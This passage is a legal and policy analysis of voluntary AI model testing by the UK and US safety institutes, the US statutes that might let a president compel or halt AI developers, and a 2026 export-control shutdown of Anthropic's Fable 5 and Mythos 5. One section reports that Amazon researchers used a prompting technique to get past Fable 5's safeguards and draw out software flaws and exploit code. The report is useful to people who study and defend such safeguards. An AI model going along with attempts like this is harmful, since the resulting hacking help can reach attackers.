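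In 2024 a parliamentary committee asked for the institute to name the models it had tested before release, summarise the results and say whether it had requested changes. The last item would have done much to settle whether voluntary testing makes models safer. Parliament has sometimes struggled even to arrange a meeting with the institute. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, added that members were unavailable on the date then offered.

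Any test of a model is also limited in what it can establish. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that evaluating a model reveals very little about the safety of a product built on it, which depends on the setting and on how people use it. In *Safety first?*, the institute still sees value in laboratory tests. Its objection is weaker for self-improving AI and bioterrorism than for everyday harms. If a model can give a novice real help with a pathogen, that is worth knowing whichever product uses the model. But a reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one, because a later user may find a way to draw out abilities that the test missed.

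### Does weakness buy trust?

Defenders of voluntary testing argue that developers are more open with these institutes because the institutes can't fine them or block a launch. A company that gives a regulator a model with its safeguards removed may be handing over evidence against itself, so its lawyers would want to supply only what the law required and to contest any bad result. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that "trusted relationships" let the institute test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports.

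Developers also benefit from testing. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* that it helps the company see whether its systems work as intended and stay ahead of criminal misuse. Microsoft made a similar agreement with UK AISI. These benefits are a sensible reason to cooperate when a test takes little time or money and the result will probably be good, but a weaker one when it might delay a valuable model by a month while a competitor launches.

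But a developer can withdraw access when it matters most. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to reports that three of the four major developers had not given the British institute the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. Relations then improved, and in August 2026 Narayan described Britain's early access to frontier models as "really, really unique", shared only with the United States, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

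Within weeks that access was in doubt. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first letting UK AISI test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model. De Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until US authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg.

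A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But UK AISI had seen Mythos and Fable early, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. The official's claim is hard to reconcile with that record unless the Americans had previously reviewed models quickly enough for UK AISI to test them before release as well.

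On 12 October Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a US reversal after British lobbying. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* is more careful, noting that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. It also notes that the announcement did not name every model under test, so it is unclear whether the institute has now seen Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

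The episode supports the worry about withdrawal, but it's a poor argument for a British statute. The obstacle was another government. Anthropic apparently still trusted the institute, and de Zoete reported daily conversations with developers, including Anthropic. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it wouldn't have applied to Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations. Congress is in a stronger position because most of these companies are based in the United States. An American statute could require them to give CAISI access whether or not they wanted to sell to anyone.

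### The British debate on a statute

The idea of a statute for UK AISI is older than this dispute. Under Keir Starmer, the Labour government was drafting an AI bill. Media reports said it was meant to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with some independence from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* discusses that plan. The bill never appeared, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports no progress on it under Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham.

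Narayan defended the voluntary system before Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti said that Britain had no real system of prior approval for AI like the one it has for medicines. He answered that AI was more like the internet than a medicine. Regulators mostly check compliance after release, he said, while UK AISI assesses models beforehand and helps developers reduce the risks. He called this combination "an appropriate starting position" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). But enforcement after release works best for harms that a government can correct, and it does little good after a pathogen has spread or a developer has lost control of a system.

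On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill that would put heavier duties on riskier systems, and for a single regulator to enforce it. It found that existing law falls mainly on those who use AI, and that regulators can neither test systems before release nor stop a release that poses unacceptable risks. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* also points out that developers deal with UK AISI voluntarily and that the institute has no statutory power. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the report concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. Biological attack is not among these areas, though the recommended prohibitions do extend to developing very powerful systems such as artificial general intelligence.

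Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, raise practical objections to a proposed body that could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. A single regulator for every sector might lack specialist knowledge and apply one approach where several are needed. An act would take time to draft and would have to deal with products that developers keep updating after release.

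The Commons business committee has proposed a different division of work that addresses the two risks more directly. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The gaps it identifies include the lack of any statutory power to access models and weak controls on training and internal deployment. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that ministers would decide what risks are acceptable, UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could pause high-risk training or prohibit deployment.

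Keeping the regulator separate partly answers the argument about trust, since the scientists who test a model would not be the people who punish its developer. Some companies would still become more guarded, knowing that a bad result could reach the regulator, but companies could no longer refuse access altogether.

In his October speech Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government plans amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now in the House of Lords, that would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. She warns in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that reporting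 duties might fall on operators of essential services, the likely victims of an incident, rather than on AI companies.

Lord Tarassenko has tabled three amendments to the same bill on statutory powers for UK AISI. The government was due to reply to the human rights committee by 14 November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

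## Which existing statutes let the executive compel an AI developer?

If an American developer refuses to cooperate with CAISI, the president can compel it only under an older statute or the Constitution. An order to halt a training run, the weeks or months of computing that produce a new model, would be the hardest to justify under those powers.

### Could a president halt a training run?

A court would probably begin with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 steel mills case, and the three categories in Justice Jackson's opinion.

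If a statute covers stopping a private company's computing, a halt falls into Jackson's first category, action that Congress has authorised. Jackson thought judges should then presume the order valid, so the developer's lawyers would argue mainly that the statute doesn't cover a halt.

If no older statute covers a halt, training runs are roughly in what Justice Jackson called the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the president authority. Jackson expected such cases to depend on "the imperatives of events" more than on legal theory. A judge might let a halt stand for a few days if a model had just copied itself out of a laboratory, but be much less willing to do so if officials had only predicted that it might.

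Truman fell into the third category, action against the will of Congress, partly because Congress had in 1947 considered and rejected letting the government seize plants to settle strikes. If Congress passed an AI statute that required reports from developers but deliberately left out a power to stop them, a president who ordered a halt would be in Truman's position. A bill that died in committee would be weaker evidence of Congress's will, since bills die for many reasons.

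Truman did not use one procedure available to him under the Defense Production Act, then less than two years old, which let the government requisition property under set conditions. Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with powers over wages and prices, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president who wanted to take over a data centre today therefore could not rely on it.

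### The Defense Production Act

Under section 101 of the Act, the president can require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and perform them ahead of its other work. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but the prison term would presumably do more to deter its executives.

An agency could use a priority contract to order a developer to test whether its new model gives novices real help with a pathogen, and the developer would have to put its staff on that job first. Commerce Department rules let a company turn down an order for a service it doesn't perform, but the leading developers already run similar tests on their own models.

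Section 101 also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation directive can tell a company to stop or reduce production of an item, which is the closest the Act comes to a power to halt training. During the Korean War, officials used the section to restrict civilian uses of steel, copper and aluminium to leave enough for weapons. A president could argue that advanced chips are similarly scarce and claim a developer's data centre for military work, displacing the training run. But if the president had recently warned that the model was dangerous, the developer would argue, with some justification, that the shortage was a pretext.

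H.R. 7688 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill to renew the Act, would restrict this power. The president could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for at most a year, plus 180 days if he personally reported to Congress that defence required it.

Recent presidents have mostly used the Defense Production Act to increase production. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* mentions pandemic supplies, the war in Ukraine and clean energy, and more recently minerals and energy production under Trump. Much of this involved money more than orders. In April 2026 Trump authorised loans, purchases and other incentives for five parts of the energy industry. Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action* explains that he also waived the usual preconditions, such as notice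 to Congress and findings on cost, as the Act allows when the president determines that a shortfall would severely impair national defence. This wide latitude to spend is little help to a president who wants to stop a company from building something.

Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that a wartime law has become a general tool of economic intervention under an ever-expanding definition of national defence. But Congress itself has broadened that definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. A court would probably give more weight to a definition that Congress widened than to one that presidents had stretched.

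### The 2023 reporting duty

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when it needs the information to administer the Act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and the Commerce Department has long used it for compulsory surveys of military suppliers.

In 2023, Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, more than any model known at the time had used. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to draw out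 dangerous behaviour.

Until official testing guidance was issued, the order asked developers for the results of any tests on several named dangers, including help with biological weapons and a model's ability to replicate itself. The list did not include skill at AI research. During this phase, developers only had to report results from tests they had chosen to run, so a company that hadn't tested for biological uplift had nothing to report about it. Linklaters nonetheless described the order as imposing testing requirements.

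In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require the reports every quarter from any company that had done a training run above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold or planned one within six months. Companies would also have to answer the department's follow-up questions. The department hadn't adopted the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the proposal went no further.

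No court ruled on whether section 705 could support such a duty. The section clearly covers a one-off survey of companies that make parts for fighter jets, but less clearly covers quarterly reports on the safety of a commercial chatbot. The department argued that the armed forces would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether American industry could make them reliable and secure. This argument is reasonable and has become stronger as the military has bought more AI. But it only justifies asking questions, and nothing in section 705 lets officials stop a developer whose answers are worrying.

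### Is the Defense Production Act still in force?

Most of the Act's powers expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. Congress has renewed them at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, but has let them lapse twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025.

Since the second lapse, Congress has renewed the Act for a few months at a time. An extension in November 2025 ran only to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). That December, the annual defence bill moved the expiry date to 30 September (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap spending act then moved it to 11 December (Congressional Record, 1 September 2026). The stopgap passed by 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House (GovCon Wire, *New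 CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*), so the repeated short extensions don't seem to reflect much hostility to the Act itself.

H.R. 7688 would renew the Act for five years. The annual defence bill could also extend it, as it did in 2025, but The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that bill's future in mid-November as uncertain and politically complicated.

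During the 2025 lapse of the Defense Production Act, agencies could not sign new contracts with priority ratings, but the law firm Haynes Boone advised its clients that agencies could arguably place new orders under existing ones. Section 705 is not among the four sections of the Act that never expire, so a president who revived Biden's reporting duty would be relying on a power that could lapse for a month because of an unrelated budget fight.

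Section 708 of the Defense Production Act survives a lapse of the act. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence, with government supervision and some protection from antitrust law. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Trump invoked it in June 2026 to bring arms manufacturers together on munitions supply. Rival AI developers might use the same section to agree on common safety tests, or even to slow down together, without fear of being prosecuted as a cartel. The government would have to show that the agreement served national defence, and no developer would have to join.

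### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president investigate, regulate, block or prohibit transactions once he declares a national emergency (section 1702). Companies must also supply information about those transactions on request, and wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

Section 1701 of the Act requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States. Section 1702 covers only property in which a foreign country or a foreign national has an interest. The government would struggle to meet either requirement in the case of an American company training a model in Texas with American staff and chips it already owns.

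A president could try to establish a foreign connection by arguing that a hostile state will steal the model or that a terrorist group abroad will use it to make a pathogen. Both are plausible foreign threats. For the second requirement, he could point to the developer's foreign shareholders, because courts in sanctions cases have read "any interest" broadly. But many large American companies have foreign shareholders, so a court that accepted this argument would give presidents emergency control over much of the economy. The foreign connection is much weaker for self-improving AI, because the feared event would happen inside the developer's own systems, even without any foreign involvement.

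In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. This proposal stayed closer to the statute's text, because both the customers and the hackers behind the declared emergency were foreign. The department didn't finish this rule under Biden either.

IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", which include films, publications and recordings. In 2020 Trump used the Act to try to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, and federal judges blocked his orders partly because of that exemption. Congress passed a statute aimed at TikTok in April 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A developer could argue that a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are also informational materials, but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

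The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* in February 2026. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and had imposed tariffs on almost every country, relying on the Act's power to "regulate" imports. Six justices held that "regulate" does not include a power to tax. They noted that no president had found a tariff power in the Act in its half century.

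After that ruling, the president can't use IEEPA to charge a fee on training runs or on the sale of access to foreigners, but he can probably use it to ban such sales. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda* quotes the three dissenters as pointing out that nobody in the case disputed the president's power to impose quotas or total embargoes. They thought it absurd that he could forbid an import but not tax it. Oddly, the harsher measure against an AI developer therefore has better legal support, at least for dealings with foreigners. Export-control law, which the Commerce Department used against an Anthropic model in June 2026, similarly applies to dealings with foreigners.

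### Purchasing rules and Federal Trade Commission orders

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the president set purchasing policy that serves economy and efficiency. Agencies can reasonably insist on test results for a model they're buying. A demand that covers everything the company builds, including models it never sells, is much more doubtful. In 2021 Biden relied on the Act to require vaccination of federal contractors' workers, and three appeals courts ruled against him. A fourth sided with him, but its ruling was vacated because he had ended the requirement.

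Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order companies to file special reports, and this power doesn't expire. The FTC used it in January 2024 to examine investments and partnerships between the big cloud companies and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the commission's job is to protect competition and consumers, it would have a stronger legal basis for asking whether a company's safety claims are true than for asking how fast its models are improving. It can also sue a company for deceiving the public about its safety practices, which gives some force to pledges that are otherwise unenforceable. It has no general power to approve or stop a training run.

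### How would a court read an old statute?

Under the major questions doctrine, when an agency or president claims a power of vast economic or political significance, the government must show clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that a power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" did not include a power to move the country away from coal. The next year it held that a power to "waive or modify" did not authorise $430 billion of student loan forgiveness.

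When the executive claims a power under a decades-old statute that nobody has used that way before, judges also suspect that Congress never granted it. This would weaken the legal case for a training halt under the Defense Production Act, because the Act's Korean War restrictions were meant to conserve scarce metals, not to limit dangerous products.

The scope of the power a president claims also matters under the major questions doctrine. A president who orders one developer to pause one run for two weeks can argue that very little money is involved, but a standing power to decide which models Americans may build would raise a major question by almost any measure. The doctrine therefore gives the executive a reason to act narrowly, company by company, even where a general rule would be fairer and easier to predict.

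In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the courts' 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. The case concerned a rule that made herring fishermen pay for the federal observers on their boats. An agency that required AI developers to host and pay for government evaluators could face a similar dispute over whether its statute authorizes the requirement.

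After *Loper Bright*, judges may still respect an agency's expertise on facts, and Congress can explicitly leave a decision to the executive. Section 101 of the Defense Production Act leaves such a decision to the president by referring to what he "deems" necessary. The ruling therefore weakens that section less than it weakens an agency rule based on a vague phrase, although a court would decide for itself whether stopping a training run counts as allocating facilities.

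### Two pandemic cases

Two Covid cases show how these principles work in a real emergency, when delay could cost lives.

In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords from evicting many tenants who couldn't pay their rent. It relied on section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944, which authorises regulations needed to stop disease from spreading between states. The agency argued that evicted families would crowd into shelters and relatives' homes and spread the virus there. Congress extended the ban once, for a month, and the CDC then kept extending it alone.

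The Supreme Court ended the eviction ban in August 2021, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. After granting a general power, Section 361 lists measures such as fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals. The majority read the general power in light of that list and found the link between evictions and the disease too remote. Even if the text had been ambiguous, the majority would have required clearer wording for a power this large, and it cited nearly $50 billion in rental aid as one sign of the scale. The justices accepted that fighting the virus was urgent but held that an agency may not act unlawfully, even for a good end.

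Suppose the CDC used the same section to order a developer to stop training a biology model because someone might design a pathogen with it. An eviction could lead to an infection within days, but the model could do so only if a user with bad intentions had a laboratory and the right materials and released the pathogen. If evictions were too remote a cause of disease, the model almost certainly is too. The separate law on dangerous pathogens applies to the people who hold them, so it wouldn't authorize the order either.

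The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issue an emergency standard, without notice and comment, when workers face "grave danger" from harmful agents or new hazards. OSHA used this power in November 2021 to tell employers with at least 100 workers to require either COVID-19 vaccination or masks and weekly tests, in a rule that covered 84 million Americans.

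The Supreme Court blocked OSHA's Covid vaccine-or-test rule for large employers in January 2022, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*. The majority reasoned that the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers workplace dangers, while people can catch Covid anywhere. It added that OSHA could regulate researchers who work with the virus. By the same reasoning, the agency could probably write safety rules for a laboratory where staff handle pathogens with an AI system's help, but it couldn't use the statute against a model whose main danger is to the public.

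The emergency didn't make up for unclear authority in either case. But on the day the Court blocked the OSHA rule, it allowed a vaccine requirement for staff at health facilities that take Medicare and Medicaid money. Congress had told the health secretary to set patient safety conditions at those facilities, and infection control was an ordinary part of that work. An emergency measure is much more likely to survive in court when it resembles what the agency already does under the same statute.

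Losing in court can also take a long time. The eviction ban lasted almost a year in its various forms, and the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided the case because the lower courts had paused their own rulings (Congressional Research Service, 2026). But the OSHA rule barely took effect. If a training run lasts four months, an order that a court strikes down in the fifth month has already achieved its purpose. That could tempt a government, but officials who expect to lose and are counting on the delay are hardly relying on existing law. The developer could also ask a judge for an emergency ruling within days.

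### Does national security change the answer?

The pandemic cases were about landlords and employers, but a government lawyer would describe a dangerous model as a national security matter, where presidents usually have more leeway. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the president cancel court orders against Iranian assets and suspend Americans' claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran. The Court upheld the suspension of claims even though no statute expressly authorised it, relying partly on a long history of similar settlements that Congress had accepted.

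The tariff case did not settle whether the major questions doctrine has exceptions for emergencies and foreign affairs, because neither side had five votes. Three justices, led by Chief Justice Roberts, applied the doctrine and rejected both exceptions. Quoting Justice Robert Jackson, they warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Three others reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text and saw no need for the doctrine. The three dissenters would have exempted foreign affairs statutes from the doctrine.

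The Roberts group also relied on a point specific to tariffs: the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone. It left open how to treat other powers that touch on foreign affairs. Courts would probably be sympathetic to an order blocking a sale of model access to a hostile government, because the president has his own constitutional authority in that area and IEEPA's text covers the transaction.

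Halting an American company's training run in America is different, even if officials sincerely fear for national security. Truman also cited national security when he seized the steel mills during a war, because weapons production needed steel. Jackson would give a president the widest latitude in using force against the outside world, but not in turning that power inward on a domestic dispute. A judge could distinguish a self-improving AI system from a strike, since a strike can't spread or copy itself. But without a statute that mentions such a threat, the judge would have to rely on the government's word that the danger is real.

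### The statutes compared

| Statute | Can it require information? | Can it require a test? | Can it stop development? | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 101 | Only as part of a contract or allocation | Possibly, through a priority contract for a service the developer already performs | Doubtful; an allocation order might displace a training run | Congress wrote it to secure supplies, and it expires on 11 December 2026 unless renewed |
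| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Yes | Not clearly; Biden's order asked for the results of tests already run | No | The information must serve the Act's purposes, and the section expires with section 101 |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, sections 1701 and 1702 | Yes, about transactions with a foreign interest | Doubtful, except perhaps as a condition of allowing a foreign transaction | It can block foreign dealings, but probably not domestic training | It needs a foreign threat and a foreign property interest, and exempts informational materials |
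| Federal Property and Administrative Services Act | Yes, from contractors | Yes, for models the government buys | No | A company can refuse the contract, and terms must serve economy and efficiency |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 6(b) | Yes | No | No | The commission's remit is competition and consumer protection |
| Public Health Service Act, section 361 | Only in connection with controlling disease | Very doubtful for an AI model | Almost certainly not | The 2021 eviction ruling ties it to measures aimed directly at disease |

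## What happened when export controls were used to stop a model?

None of the older statutes gives the president clear power to stop an American company from offering a model to Americans. In June 2026 the Commerce Department got that result anyway, using export-control law. Three days after Anthropic launched two models, the department told the company it needed a licence before any foreigner could use them. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5, the one open to the public, stayed off for 19 days.

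### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main authority over "dual-use" exports, which are civilian products and knowledge that could also help a foreign military. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations.

These regulations cover items, which can be software, commodities such as chips, or "technology". Technology here means information, such as the process for making an advanced chip, that someone needs to develop, produce or use another item. A company must get a licence before exporting an item to any destination or buyer for which BIS controls it.

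A company can export technology without sending anything abroad. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. If an engineer in California explains a restricted chip design to a colleague from India who is on a work visa, the company has exported the design to India. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* traces Anthropic's shutdown to this rule, which made each user's nationality matter as well as their location.

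BIS usually adds a control by publishing a regulation. To act faster, it can notify a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a named export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without notice and comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It doesn't publish them, and they often come before a broader public rule. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received one as recently as 2025.

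The government had tried once before to control AI models themselves. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations on the export control list. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and nobody enforced it.

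### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had let the US government and UK AISI test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order setting up voluntary reviews. Bloomberg saw a copy, and its report in Business Standard quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, telling Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

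Anthropic disabled both models within hours. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, that it was complying but disagreed with the decision. The restriction also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

Talks began immediately, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. That week two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick asking for information about the restrictions, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. They included Obernolte and Lieu, who had led the House task force on AI. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5, sued the government to overturn the order.

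Lutnick sent a second letter on Friday 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) puts the list at more than a hundred companies plus some government agencies. Fable 5 remained under export controls. Lutnick also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*).

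On 30 June a third letter, seen by Reuters, ended the licence requirement for both models. DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which further partners should get Mythos 5, so the government kept some influence over access after the legal requirement ended.

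### What prompted the first letter?

The government published no reasons at the time. Anthropic and the officials who spoke to reporters agree that the trouble began when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagree about how serious the bypass was.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow problem. The researchers had used a prompting technique that got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is fairly persuasive about the reported technique,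 but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and is also the source for CAISI's opinion.

A senior administration official told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking ability, and that Anthropic didn't take the government's concerns seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call, only asking the company to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei was at a wellness retreat that day.

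David Sacks, who had by then left his White House job, gave the administration's version under his own name. He said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. An official quoted by Axios said the administration had first tried to get the company to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

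Another explanation is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this explanation rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised this concern.

The outcome of the dispute gives some support to Anthropic's account. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Days later the department lifted the controls. If officials had evidence that people could unlock all of Mythos, a classifier aimed at one technique seems a small remedy. But they may have cared more about the promises Anthropic made in the talks.

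### Does export law cover a model used over the internet?

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies the two legal grounds cited in the first letter. Both hold only if a model is an item under the regulations and letting someone use it is an export.

When a customer uses Fable 5, they send a prompt and get an answer while the weights stay on servers. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might be controlling.

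The weights are the easiest to treat as technology, but ordinary customers never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might need some of them to fix the flaw. The first letter shut those employees out. Lutnick didn't exempt them until two weeks later, and then only for Mythos 5.

The government could instead control the model's answers. Working attack code is arguably information necessary to develop or use a hacking tool, and the regulations cover some hacking tools. This argument is fairly strong for answers that contain exploits, but it doesn't apply to harmless ones such as cover letters. To justify banning every foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the fact in dispute. If older public models can write the same exploit,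 it is also harder to argue that Fable's version is necessary.

The government could instead treat access itself as the export. This would best explain the letter's breadth, but it conflicts with BIS's past advice. In an analysis published by Mondaq, Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which cloud companies have long relied. They treat remote use of software as outside export control when the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend BIS's authority to foreign remote access. A pending bill doesn't prove that BIS lacks the power, since legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency already has. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS itself had pushed for the bill, apparently because it thought a change in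 the statute was necessary, which is more awkward for the government.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A model that finds unknown flaws in important software fits that description well in ordinary English, and the word "interim" suits a quick, temporary measure. An interim control can also take the form of informing a person that a licence is required. But the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment, so a court would want to know whether officials had done that for frontier models before 12 June. The legal meaning of "technology" is also a problem because, as Mayer Brown points out, the letter doesn't name any item that someone would need Fable or Mythos to develop, produce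 or use.

**Section 744.22(b)** of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported abilities of these models give the worry a factual basis, because foreign spies would want a tool that breaks into computers. The provision fits better still if the story about a China-linked group is true. The scale of the remedy is harder to justify, because Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in every country, whatever they wanted the model for. The customer that sued, for example, had employees in Canada. The government could argue that a Russian agent can pose as a Canadian online, but it would then be using a rule about particular countries to restrict access worldwide.

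The military-intelligence ground therefore looks sound for a narrower order, such as one barring access from China and Russia, but weak for the order Lutnick gave. The emerging-technology ground is broader but depends on new answers to both basic questions. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", while the Cato Institute doubts that Congress meant these provisions to cover AI models.

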